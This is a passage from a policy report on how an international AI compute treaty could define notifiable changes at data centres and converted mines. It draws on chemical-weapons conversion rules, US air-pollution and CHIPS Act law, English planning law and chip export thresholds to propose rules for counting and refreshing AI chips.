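5. The state sends detailed plans at least 180 days before conversion begins, including the layout before and after. The Council and the state should agree the plans for conversion and verification at least 60 days before it begins.
6. For ten years after the OPCW's Director-General certifies that the work is complete, inspectors can enter at any time and the state must report every year. The Council then decides what checks should continue.

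The state must destroy all the plant's specialised equipment and remove the building features that distinguish it from an ordinary chemical works. The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and chemicals close to them, while Schedules 2 and 3 include chemicals with more legitimate uses. The converted plant may not make, process or consume chemicals on Schedule 1 or 2, and it may produce other highly toxic chemicals only if the Executive Council decides that this would pose no risk to the Convention.

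A different section of Part V offers a way to measure standby capability. Some states temporarily converted weapons plants so that they could destroy weapons there. Such a plant must be no fitter for weapons production than one that is closed and under maintenance, and must take at least as long to restart production. A treaty covering AI halls could also use restart time. For example, it might keep a hall on the register for as long as its owner could bring a stated number of H100-equivalents into use there within 90 days of receiving the chips. The parties would have to negotiate the figure, but inspectors could check it against the equipment on site without having to establish the owner's intent.

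### Chemical plants that remain in use

The Convention also allows states to make small quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals at declared facilities for purposes such as research and medicine. According to OPCW (2020), a state must give at least 180 days' notice of planned changes to what it has declared about these facilities, the same notice required before most new ones start operating.

The deadline is much shorter for ordinary industrial plants that handle Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above set quantities. Under Parts VII and VIII of the Verification Annex, the state declares the activities it expects at these plants at least 60 days before each calendar year begins. It must declare any further declarable activity planned after that at least five days before the activity starts.

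Five days is short notice, but it supplements an annual forecast. The same combination could work at data centres already on an AI treaty's register, where an operator would forecast a year's chip deliveries and send a separate notice only for something outside the forecast. It would work badly for a mine being converted to AI computing. The mine would have no forecast on file, so its government might first hear of the conversion five days before the AI work began.

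### What carries over to AI computing

The nuclear and chemical rules use physical definitions. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, and inspectors at a converted chemical plant may take samples to check that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. Inspectors can identify an AI chip just as reliably, but the same GPU can train a language model, forecast the weather or render a film, so finding one shows what the site is capable of but not how it is being used.

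For the same reason, the Convention's idea of specialised equipment is hard to apply to a data centre. It was already hard to apply to chemical plants, and OPCW's *Declarations for Chemical Weapons Production Facilities* (2008) includes an annex on how to determine which equipment is specialised. Very little equipment in an AI hall is useful only for AI. Scientific supercomputers also need liquid cooling and fast networks, and any large factory may need the transformers. Such equipment can reasonably count as evidence of capacity, but treating it as proof of purpose, or requiring its destruction, would penalise many owners who have nothing to do with AI.

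Physical definitions also last longer. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that the Convention's list of chemicals was first amended in 2019, 22 years after the Convention entered into force. NVIDIA followed the H100 with the much faster B200 in about two years. An AI treaty should therefore keep its chip scores, power limits and equipment lists in an annex that the parties can revise without amending the treaty, as the IAEA and a state can revise their Subsidiary Arrangements. The duty to notify should stay in the main text, where it is harder to weaken.

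Frequent sales and new tenants also make facility attachments difficult to use. An attachment takes a long time to negotiate, which is worthwhile when the same organisation will run the plant for years. Even after an operator has filed its declaration, Euratom inspectors have up to six months to send their initial observations. SWI acquired an interest in 15 mining facilities in a single transaction. If a treaty body tried to negotiate a separate attachment for each, some could have new tenants before it finished.

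The low-threshold agreement could cover a very large number of sites, so Euratom's single decision for several small holders is a better model for it. One standard list of notifiable changes would apply to every site, whoever owned it. The high-threshold agreement would cover fewer, larger sites, and individual attachments would be worth the effort for those that had finished converting.

The Convention's duties fall on the state, so they continue when a site changes owners. If the owner of a converted chemical plant sells it in the fourth year, the state must still give inspectors access for six more years. An AI treaty could place the same duty on the state and leave domestic law to bind each new owner. Some tenants will also want to keep the details of their machines from the landlord and from foreign officials. INFCIRC/153 partly addresses this by requiring the IAEA to be prepared to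 examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises without taking a copy away.

The approval procedure in section D is a poor fit for most conversions to AI. It was designed for plants leaving a prohibited activity, with a cut-off date for requests, whereas a mine is moving towards an activity that an AI treaty would limit or monitor but not ban. The procedure takes at least 180 days, and much longer if a member objects. If a treaty already requires approval for chip transfers, as Scher and colleagues propose, the chips can be refused without a vote on the building. Section D would be more useful if a treaty forced the owner of a large AI data centre to give it up and the owner wanted to keep the building for something else.

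Neither regime offers much help with routine refresh, the replacement of equipment that leaves a site's purpose and capacity within agreed limits. ONR's inspectors check whether maintenance has altered the use, function or capacity of essential equipment, which is a sensible test but sets no numerical threshold. The chemical rule is more definite. At a weapons plant awaiting destruction, the state may carry out maintenance for safety reasons but may not replace any process equipment. A working data centre could not operate under that rule, because its staff routinely have to replace failed chips, pumps and power supplies.

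## How domestic law separates routine replacement from real change

Domestic law offers more help with routine replacement, because factories and power stations constantly replace equipment and their owners go to court over which replacements count as a change. American air-pollution law, English planning law and the American rules for subsidised chip factories take different approaches.

### When repairs become a "modification"

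New Source Review is the American permit programme for large new sources of air pollution, such as power stations and refineries. Before building one, the owner must obtain a permit and show that the plant will have state-of-the-art pollution controls. Plants older than the programme do not need this permit until their owners modify them. Retrofitting the controls is expensive, so owners have a strong reason to describe building work as maintenance.

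The Clean Air Act defines a modification as any physical change, or change in the method of operation, that increases a plant's emissions of an air pollutant or adds a new pollutant. Read literally, "any physical change" includes replacing a valve, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has always exempted "routine maintenance, repair and replacement". But for decades it had no general definition of "routine".

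The leading case concerned Port Washington, a coal plant owned by the Wisconsin Electric Power Company (WEPCO). Its five units dated from 1935 to 1950 and originally had a capacity of 80 MW each. After a consultant found cracks in the steam drums in 1984, WEPCO reduced the output of three units and shut a fourth. It then proposed an $87.5 million renovation to restore every unit to 80 MW and keep the plant running until 2010, instead of retiring the units in the 1990s as it had planned.

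Clay (1988), in *Physical Change at a Major Stationary Source*, gave the EPA's view that this work was not routine. The memorandum weighed five factors:

- **Nature and extent.** WEPCO would replace many major components, including four steam drums, each 60 feet long, over four years.
- **Purpose.** The work would extend the plant's life, whereas maintenance would keep it in its present condition.
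- **Frequency.** WEPCO had never replaced a steam drum at any of its coal-fired plants.
- **Cost.** On an annualised basis, the renovation would cost about 15% as much as a new plant.

A federal appeals court agreed in 1990 that the renovation was not routine. An EPA memo on the ruling quotes the judges' concern that the opposite reading "would open vistas of indefinite immunity" for old plants. But the court sided with WEPCO in rejecting the EPA's use of the renovated plant's full potential emissions to calculate the increase under New Source Review, according to ELR's summary of the judgment, *Wisconsin Elec. Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990).

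The two sides also disagreed about the baseline. WEPCO argued that it was only restoring the plant's design capacity of 400 MW. But by 1988 the four working units could produce only 240 MW in total, so the renovation would raise capacity by two-thirds. Clay considered the original design irrelevant to New Source Review.

The same argument could arise over an AI hall built for 10,000 H100-equivalents that holds only 2,000. If its declared baseline is the design capacity, the owner can add 8,000 without reporting any growth. The declaration should therefore record installed chips separately from unused capacity.

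### Why the case-by-case test produced so much litigation

The five factors have no fixed weights, so two competent lawyers can reach opposite conclusions about the same boiler. They can also disagree about the standard of comparison, because a plant may replace a large component only once in its life even though every year another plant somewhere in the industry replaces one. Jaffe (2012) identifies the central issue in *United States v. Louisiana Generating*, in which the EPA won a ruling under the WEPCO factors, as whether the work has to be routine for the individual unit or for the industry. Jaffe did not find the court's careful analysis completely convincing.

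Many plant owners learned how the EPA interpreted the exemption for routine replacement only when it sued them. Project Finance's *When Power Plant Repairs Go Too Far* describes how lawsuits in 1999 and 2000 surprised utilities because the agency had never clearly explained the exemption. *United States v. Ohio Edison Co* (S.D. Ohio, 2003) dealt with eleven projects at a single power station, Sammis. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had to defend work it had done at its Bull Run plant in 1988. One issue was whether TVA had fair notice, when it did the work, of the standards its opponents later relied on.

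Owners could ask for a ruling before starting work, but the EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Non-Attainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2003) put the average wait at a year. The agency argued that some owners avoided the problem by patching old equipment or installing inferior parts, which made plants less safe and less efficient. One commenter disagreed that the line was so unclear, telling the EPA that an engineer can easily distinguish a repair of leaking pipes by permanent staff from a refurbishment that needs a long shutdown and years of planning.

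Owners would have less to dispute under an AI treaty that required only a notice, because a notice costs far less than pollution controls. That advantage would shrink if owners had to stop work for months while they waited for approval.

### The 20% rule and its defeat

In 2003 the EPA tried to settle most cases with a number. Its new rule automatically treated a replacement as routine if it met four conditions:

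1. The new component was identical to the old one or did the same job.
2. The work cost no more than 20% of the replacement value of the "process unit", roughly a complete production line or a boiler with its turbine and generator.
3. The unit's basic design parameters, such as its maximum hourly fuel consumption, stayed the same.
4. The unit still complied with its legal emission limits.

The 20% figure was a safe harbour, so work above it was still judged case by case. EPA defended the figure as well below the 50% at which a related programme considers whether a rebuilt plant is effectively new, and close to the cost of retrofitting pollution controls at a power station. Commenters proposed thresholds from 0.1% (for electricity producers) to 50%.

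The agency also said that 20% was consistent with the WEPCO ruling because the Port Washington renovation would have exceeded it. It calculated that the project cost 22% or 29% of an estimated $321 million replacement value, depending on which of two cost figures was used. But Clay's 1988 method had given 15%, so under that method the best-known example of non-routine work would have met the cost condition.

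Environmental groups found that 13 of the 14 projects they examined in an enforcement case against the Tennessee Valley Authority cost less than 4% of the unit's replacement value. The EPA replied that such projects should be exempt in future if they met the rule's other conditions. The rule also applied a single percentage to very different industries, although the National Academies expected the cost and frequency of repairs to vary by sector and type of equipment.

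Critics objected that an owner could replace a whole unit in stages. The EPA required owners to combine related projects, but it did not require this just because projects took place during the same shutdown. It rejected a running total over several years, partly because an owner might discover after starting work that the project did not qualify.

The rule never took effect because the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended it two days before its start date and later struck it down in *New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The judges held that "any physical change" covers cheap changes as well as expensive ones if emissions rise. Congress had chosen emissions as the limit, so the EPA could not substitute cost. The court recognised that agencies may overlook trivial increases in emissions, but the 20% rule would have exempted much larger ones.

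This judgment depended on the wording of one statute and does not prevent a treaty from using a numerical threshold. The lesson for a drafter is to measure what the treaty limits. A threshold based on cost could require notice of a new roof, which adds no computing capacity, but exempt the replacement of 1,000 H100s with 1,000 B200s, which adds about 1,500 H100-equivalents.

The case-by-case test was still causing uncertainty in 2026. A bill in Congress, the *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* (2025), would narrow the definition of a modification. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the amended definition would cover only changes that raise a plant's maximum hourly emissions and would exempt certain reliability, efficiency or safety projects. Bill Sponsor's tracking page for the bill showed no House vote by late April 2026.

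The EPA's separate May proposal, *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), would let owners build non-emitting parts of a project before they receive the air permit. It gives wiring, piping and some cement pads as examples and names data centres among the projects that would benefit. Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) notes that the owner bears the loss if the agency later refuses the permit.

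An AI treaty meant to reveal standby capacity should not copy this approach, because wiring and pipes emit no pollution but are much of what makes an AI hall ready for chips.

### Change of use in English planning law

In England, an owner needs planning permission for "development", which under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 includes building work and any "material change in the use" of land or buildings. Work that affects only a building's interior generally does not count. If an owner guts a building and leaves its walls alone, as the owner of a mine might do, the need for permission therefore depends on whether the use has materially changed.

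The Act does not define "material". Planning authorities compare the character of the use before and after, including its effects on neighbours, and decide as a matter of fact and degree whether the change is material. A new occupier or product may not be enough. In *East Barnet Urban District Council v British Transport Commission* (1962), the High Court upheld a finding that switching a site from storing coal to storing crated vehicles was not a material change.

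The result also depends on the planning unit, which is the area of land the authority assesses. The main guidance comes from *Burdle v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1972), in which the judges had to consider whether the unit was a whole car breaker's yard or only the lean-to where the owners sold goods. The usual starting point is the whole area that one occupier holds. If the site has one main purpose, its secondary activities belong to that use, and if it has several activities with none dominant, the whole site has a mixed use. A part becomes a separate unit when it is physically distinct and the occupier uses it for an unrelated purpose.

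Suppose a miner fills one of fifty containers with AI chips. The change looks trivial across the whole site, where it affects 2% of the containers, but it is a complete change of use if that container is assessed alone. If a treaty left the choice of area until after the change, the owner would have reason to argue for the larger one. The most useful lesson the drafter can take from planning law is that the treaty's declarations should fix the boundaries of each site and hall in advance.

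The English treatment of secondary uses would be harder to adopt. A use that ordinarily goes with the main one, as an office does with a factory, is ancillary and needs no separate permission. In a 2002 case about Harrods, the Court of Appeal did not accept that landing the chairman's helicopter on the roof was ordinarily incidental to running a department store. But a car factory could plausibly describe 24 H100s in its design office as ancillary. Under the low-threshold agreement, those chips form a covered cluster wherever they are, so the treaty should have no exemption for ancillary computing.

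Planning law is also lenient about growth. More of the same activity, known as intensification, is a material change only if it alters the character of the use. In *Guildford Rural District Council v Penny* (1959), the number of caravans in a field rose from eight to 27, and the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that there had been no material change. It reached a similar result in 2012, in a case Hertfordshire County Council brought over a scrapyard's increased throughput. Going from eight H100s to 27 would not much change the character of a computer room, but it would cross the low threshold of 16.

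The Use Classes Order groups similar uses together, and a move within one class is not development, so not every change needs a separate inquiry. Ministers created no class for data centres when they overhauled the Order in 2020. Applicants and authorities have commonly put them in Class B8 (storage or distribution) alongside warehouses, although some treat them as outside every class. If B8 is correct, a warehouse can become a data centre without a material change of use, unless a condition on its existing permission prevents this. The owner would still usually need permission for large outdoor chillers, generators or a substation.

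A treaty that used a category such as "data processing" would have the same gap, because a Bitcoin mine and an AI hall both process data. The treaty would need to distinguish AI computing from other computing, which planning authorities seldom need to do.

### The CHIPS guardrails

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. For ten years after the award, recipients must limit their expansion in "foreign countries of concern", which include China and Russia. The government can recover the whole subsidy from a company that breaks this condition.

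The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which administers the programme, set the test in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). An existing plant undergoes a "material expansion" if adding a cleanroom, production line or other physical space raises its capacity by more than 5%. The increase is measured against the capacity recorded in the company's agreement with the government. Plants making older "legacy" chips are exempt unless such additions raise their capacity by 10% or more. The 10% wording was still in place in mid-2026, according to *Significant renovations* in the online federal code (eCFR).

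The 5% test includes "a series of such additions", and NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that both percentages apply to growth over the full ten years. A plant with a recorded capacity of 100,000 wafers a year can build space for 3,000 more, but a second addition of 3,000 would bring the total increase to 6% and break the limit. If the baseline rose after each addition, the plant could grow 5% a year and be 63% larger after ten years. The EPA's rule had no comparable running total.

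Companies warned NIST that a plant's output changes from quarter to quarter and often falls short of its design capacity. NIST responded by measuring capacity per year instead of per month and writing each plant's baseline into the agreement. If a plant is under construction or expansion when the company signs, the government may record its planned capacity. WEPCO and the EPA, by contrast, were arguing about the baseline after the company had designed its renovation. An AI treaty should follow the CHIPS approach and have both sides agree on the baseline before any dispute begins.

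NIST's decision to count only new space would not work for AI. The proposed rule had also counted new equipment, but companies objected that ordinary upgrades inside existing cleanrooms could then exceed the limit. NIST accepted that cleanroom space indicates a plant's capacity and is easier to monitor. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that the Commerce Department wanted to catch "even modest transactions" while allowing normal upgrades. In an AI hall, however, a normal upgrade to newer chips can expand capacity without adding floor space.

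The first version also seemed to leave out new plants, because it defined expansion as growth at "an existing facility". NIST corrected this drafting mistake three months later in a second rule, also titled *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), which adds any construction of a new semiconductor plant to the definition. An AI treaty that defined change only as growth over a baseline would make the same mistake with an unregistered mine.

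The CHIPS rule's duty to notify is a better model. A company must report any planned significant transaction that may involve a material expansion, even if it believes an exception applies. The notice gives current and planned capacity, and the chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify it. NIST estimated that it would receive no more than ten notices a year and that each would take two hours to prepare. Under New Source Review, an owner who thinks work is routine can simply start, and the regulator may not hear of it for years. Under the CHIPS rule, the disagreement comes up while the company can still change its plans.

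### Four kinds of test compared

| Test | Example | Advantage | Weakness at AI sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed changes | Modifications named in an American nuclear licence | Owners can look up the answer | New techniques may not be on the list |
| Percentage growth over a baseline | CHIPS limits of 5% and 10% | Owners and inspectors can calculate the answer | A mine starts from zero, and a small percentage of a huge site is a lot of computing |
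| Change of purpose | England's material change of use | It can apply before any equipment arrives | It misses growth in the same use and empty halls with no declared purpose |
| Case-by-case judgement | The EPA's five factors | It can deal with unforeseen cases | Answers are slow and hard to predict |

A percentage limit is least useful when a site's baseline computing capacity is very small or very large. A Bitcoin mine has a baseline of zero H100-equivalents, so a single AI chip would exceed any percentage limit. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 5% allowance would let the owner add 5,000 without notice. In under three days, those chips alone could complete a training run that Scher and colleagues' draft would prohibit. A percentage limit therefore also needs a fixed maximum in H100-equivalents.

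A change of purpose is a natural trigger for notification when a cryptocurrency miner signs a lease with an AI company, because both parties know what the building is for. Some electricity rules already treat mining as a separate category. But a trigger based on purpose would miss a hall that the owner finishes before finding a tenant, so the treaty would also need to list finishing a hall as a notifiable change.

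For most sites, the best starting point is a list of notifiable changes. The list should include the first conversion of an unregistered site to AI computing, the completion of a hall that is ready for AI equipment, and any increase in installed capacity above a fixed number of H100-equivalents. Under the high-threshold agreement, a percentage could be added for registered sites, since 5% of 5,000 H100s is 250, which is manageable. Under the low-threshold agreement, the definition would have to rely almost entirely on the fixed number, because a site can cross the threshold by adding one or two servers.

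Regulators would still have to judge changes that nobody had foreseen, but owners should not have to wait a year for an answer. Under English planning law, an owner can apply for a certificate confirming that a proposed use is lawful, and the authority normally has eight weeks to decide. A treaty could require national regulators to give similar rulings within a fixed time. As under the CHIPS rule, an unsure owner would file the notice first and argue about the exemption afterwards.

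## Set the rule for new and replaced chips

A limit in H100-equivalents works only if owners know which chips to count and how to score them. Most equipment is easy to score. A Bitcoin mine that swaps 5,000 machines for 5,000 faster ones has zero H100-equivalents before and after, because mining ASICs do no multiply-accumulate work. The swap is routine however much it costs. If the same mine takes delivery of three servers with eight H100s each, it goes from zero to 24 H100-equivalents and passes the low threshold of 16.

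Bringing in AI chips is the trigger closest to what an AI treaty would limit, because the chips do the computing. A lease or a cooling pump only suggests that AI computing may follow. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors at a data centre would end up looking for AI chips anyway, and that a duty to report every data centre above, say, 5 MW could cover sensitive government sites. A treaty needs earlier triggers too, but if an owner fails to report at any of them, by mistake or on purpose, this one still applies when the chips arrive.

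### Which chips count

Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft describes AI chips in general terms, leaves a precise definition to an annex, and bases its rule on a cluster's total capacity. If an owner could set up the chips to train or run AI, and their combined score is above the threshold, the state must have them monitored. This is sensible because a chip's name reveals little. Google's TPU is an ASIC, just as a Bitcoin chip is, so a treaty that exempted "ASICs" would exempt some of the best AI hardware.

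Adding up every chip, however, would also count ordinary office laptops. The draft's list of AI chips includes neural processing units (NPUs), the small AI processors in many new laptops. An NPU that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 320, so 792 such laptops have the same total TPP as sixteen H100s. Read literally, the draft would treat an office with 800 of them as a covered cluster. A treaty therefore needs a minimum TPP below which a chip does not count.

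American export controls already use such minimums. The current list entry for AI chips, 3A090, appears in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. The entry combines TPP with "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The density test covers small chips that a buyer could install in larger numbers to make up for their lower speed.

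| Rule | Threshold in TPP | In H100-equivalents | What the rule measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090, upper band | 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | 0.30 or 0.10 | One chip |
| 3A090, lower band | 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2 | 0.15 or 0.10 | One chip |
| January 2026 rule on sales to China | Below 21,000, with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Below 1.33 | One chip |
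| November 2026 rule on remote access | Above 12,000,000 | Above 758 | Computing that a data centre provides to certain foreign companies |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Above 253,440 | Above 16 | All the AI chips in a cluster |

The January rule makes export licences easier to get for chips below both of its limits, such as NVIDIA's H200. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the November rule, which requires a licence when an exporter knows that its chips will go to a data centre serving Chinese companies on that scale. The November rule also applies if the data centre starts such work after the chips arrive, so it has its own change-of-use test.

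The two bands in 3A090 apply to each chip separately because the bureau controls shipments. A treaty that adds up all the chips on a site does not need the density test, since a hundred slow chips count the same as ten chips that are ten times as fast. It should also leave out the American exemption for chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. That exemption keeps the rule from affecting video gamers, but it would also exempt a former cryptocurrency mine full of gaming cards.

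A reasonable minimum for a treaty would be a TPP of 1,600, the lowest figure in the American entry. It would exclude the laptops and include most of the graphics cards discussed below. An owner could try to evade it by using chips that score 1,599, and 159 of them would match sixteen H100s. The exemption for chips below the minimum should therefore not cover chips networked to run AI together. Inspectors would find this exception harder to apply than a score because it depends on use, but an owner would have difficulty giving another reason for racks of small networked chips.

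### Chips that fit no category

Any definition based on the design of today's chips will go out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's first export thresholds, from October 2022, depended partly on the speed of a chip's links to other chips. NVIDIA then sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the thresholds after a year. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the revision also introduced a duty to notify the government about exports of certain chips just below the new limit.

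Inspectors would miss some AI chips if they looked only for high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Scher and colleagues suggest that monitors could recognise current AI chips partly by their large amount of this memory. But NVIDIA now sells an AI chip for inference (running a finished model), the Groq 3, that relies on about 500 megabytes of memory on the processor itself, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a system in which the Groq 3, a GPU and a general-purpose processor each handle a different phase of AI work.

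The bureau puts the burden of proof for unfamiliar chips on manufacturers. When a chip factory or packaging company exports a processor made with an advanced process, the bureau presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The company can rebut this with a datasheet from an approved designer or, in some cases, by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (NVIDIA's newest GPU, the Rubin, has 336 billion). Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrowed these options for designers without approved or authorised status.

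A treaty could extend this presumption to site owners, so that a chip without an official score would count as an AI chip until its designer or a laboratory supplied one. Until then, owners would need a default score, perhaps 3.5 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, which is about what the Rubin achieves. That would encourage owners to obtain the real figure, but it would be absurd for Bitcoin machines, since an 18 MW mine would count as 63,000 H100-equivalents. The annex should therefore list known mining ASICs with a score of zero.

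Laboratory testing has a precedent in American export policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of the chips before an exporter can send them to China under its easier review policy. The exporter must also explain any change in specifications since the model's launch. In January, for example, press reports put the Rubin's memory bandwidth at 22 terabytes per second, but NVIDIA's page for the product now on sale lists 19.2. A treaty should therefore score chips by their specifications on delivery rather than those announced at launch.

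### Graphics cards left over from mining

NVIDIA's RTX 3080, a graphics card popular with Ethereum miners, performs about 119 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 1,900, or 0.12 H100-equivalents. A mine that still has 134 of them is over the low threshold, and one with 10,000 has about 1,200 H100-equivalents. Yet none of these cards is a controlled chip under 3A090, because each has a TPP below 4,800 and NVIDIA sold them to gamers.

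Scher and colleagues' draft would count the cards if their owner could "effectively" repurpose them, which the owner could reasonably dispute. Mining rigs usually connect each card through a single slow data lane, and an RTX 3080 typically has 10 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H100. In their current rigs, 134 cards would train a large model much more slowly than sixteen H100s. But the owner could move them into better servers, and many small models fit on a single card, so running copies of them would require little communication between cards. Scher and Thiergart warn that gaming GPUs could cause major problems for verification if developers learned to pool them effectively, as cryptocurrency miners have pooled computing power before. They also think whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably notice a large attempt.

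The treaty should count these cards at their full score, with no discount for poor wiring, because the owner can improve the wiring without adding chips. A rule based on deliveries would miss cards already on the site, so the owner should declare them as part of the site's baseline when the treaty enters into force. Some miners with no interest in AI would then have to register under the low-threshold agreement. If the high-threshold agreement started at 2,000 H100-equivalents, a mine would need about 16,600 of these cards before it had to register.

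Even a chip sold for mining may need a test. In 2021 NVIDIA released a line of mining cards without display outputs. The most powerful, the CMP 170HX, used a cut-down version of the processor in the A100, the company's leading AI chip at the time, with some of its arithmetic restricted. The rule should therefore give a zero score only to chips that physically lack multiply-accumulate circuits, whatever the maker calls them.

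### Crates, spares and broken chips

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, chips can form a covered cluster before they are installed or switched on. A site notice should follow the same rule, because staff in a finished hall can move a server from its crate to a rack in hours, while inspectors may need weeks to arrange a visit. If chips counted only once installed, an owner could legally keep thousands in crates next to an empty hall without giving notice.

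Counting chips on arrival means that a distributor's warehouse can exceed the threshold with no computer running. The register should list it as a store so that nobody mistakes it for a conversion. Under the draft, monitors would follow every new chip from the factory until someone installs it in a declared cluster. An inspector could therefore check a store against the custody records and notice, for example, if the records showed 500 chips delivered but only 400 were there.

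Data centres also keep spare chips to replace ones that fail. If the declared baseline includes the spares, moving one from the shelf to a server leaves the baseline unchanged and needs no notice. The declaration should still list installed and stored chips separately, because a sudden increase in chips listed as spares could be preparation for an expansion.

Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body has arranged to certify its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight or salvage their parts without permission. This prevents an owner from writing off good chips and moving them elsewhere, but it conflicts with normal repairs. Suppose 5% of the chips in a hall of 5,000 H100s fail in a year. If the owner buys 250 replacements, the hall is counted as having 5,250 H100s until the certificates arrive. Returning a failed board to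 the manufacturer could also require 14 days' notice, because it could count as a transfer of AI chips.

The treaty could solve the counting problem by letting owners subtract failed chips once they are in a container with an inspector's seal. It could also give general permission for warranty returns to listed repair centres. Working chips that an owner replaces need closer attention, because five thousand used H100s are enough to fill a hall at another converted mine. Owners should therefore state in a refresh notice where the old chips are going.

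### What a refresh does to capacity

Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years. An owner who replaces old chips usually buys the latest model, and can greatly increase a hall's computing capacity without drawing more power.

Consider a 7 MW hall with 5,000 H100s, at 1.4 kW each. In late 2026 the owner replaces them with Rubins. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubins in a 100 MW data centre, or 2.5 kW each, so the same hall can run 2,800. A Rubin performs 4,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 17,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length gives two different scores:

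4,000 × 16 = 64,000

17,500 × 8 = 140,000

The Rubin performs 35,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, which again gives 140,000. An H100 scores 15,840 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

| | H100s | Rubins, 16-bit score | Rubins, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the 7 MW hall | 5,000 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 4.04 | 8.84 |
| H100-equivalents in the hall | 5,000 | 11,300 | 24,700 |
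| Growth | – | 2.3 times | 4.9 times |

The higher score is the better guide to training. NVIDIA projects that the Rubin system can train a certain type of large model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as its predecessor, which used Blackwell chips such as the B200. This is a manufacturer's forecast for a favourable case, but the implied fourfold gain per chip is much closer to the 3.5-fold gain from the higher score than to the 1.6-fold gain from the 16-bit score. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* also reports a 3.5-fold improvement in training speed. The article's fivefold figure for inference should not go into the calculation, because NVIDIA marks that specification as sparse.

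Less favourable assumptions about power do not change the result much. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server seller 2CRSi, gives roughly 24 kW for a machine with eight Rubins, or 3 kW each. A 6 MW hall could then run 2,000 Rubins, and its capacity would still rise about 3.5 times on the highest score. This generation is not unusual either. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves 1.6-fold each year, which would come to 6.6-fold over the four years between the H100 and the Rubin.

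After the refresh, the hall in the example has the same owner, tenant, address and electricity bill, and 44% fewer GPUs. But under the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft, it could complete a prohibited training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours, down from 2.3 days. The most noticeable change might be the plumbing, because some halls cool their H100s with air and 2CRSi offers no air-cooled version of the Rubin.

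The draft's research restrictions would eventually slow this growth because they cover the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Once every hall had the best existing chips, replacing them could add little. The increase would be large but would happen only once. Under a high-threshold agreement without such a restriction, a similar jump would happen every few years.

### Four rules for replacement chips

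A treaty could exempt a replacement if the new chip is the same model, if the number of chips stays the same, if capacity rises by less than a set percentage, or if it rises by less than a fixed amount. The table applies each rule to four changes. The first three are in the hall of 5,000 H100s, and the fourth is in a data centre that already has 40,000 Rubins. The percentage is 5%, as in the CHIPS rule, and the fixed amount is 1,000 H100-equivalents.

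| Exemption | 250 failed H100s replaced with H100s | One rack of 72 Rubins replaces 129 H100s | Rubins replace all the H100s | 20 racks of Rubins added to a site with 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, one for one | No notice | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| Same number of chips | No notice | No notice | No notice | Notice |
| Rise of up to 5% | No notice | Notice | Notice | No notice |
| Rise of up to 1,000 H100-equivalents | No notice | No notice | Notice | Notice |

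The same-model rule is the easiest to follow because a technician only has to check the part number. It suits repairs while the model is still available, but manufacturers discontinue models, and owners sometimes have to replace a failed chip with a newer one. If every such replacement required a notice, inspectors would receive reports about single chips. The rule works well as a safe harbour for ordinary repairs, alongside another rule for everything else.

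A rule based on the number of chips would miss the most important case, the full refresh, which reduces the number of GPUs from 5,000 to 2,800 while raising capacity almost fivefold. If the owner found enough power for 5,000 Rubins, the hall would have about 44,000 H100-equivalents and still need no notice under this rule. Inspectors might prefer to count chips because they can do so without trusting a datasheet, but even the count can be disputed. A Rubin GPU contains two processor dies (separate pieces of silicon), and NVIDIA's specification lists 12 chips per GPU once the memory is included.

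A percentage threshold scales with a site's size, so a large operator does not have to report each new server. Regulators can also apply percentages to computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation from January 2025, barred certain approved companies from placing more than 25% of their total TPP outside a group of countries, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The government never enforced the rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026.

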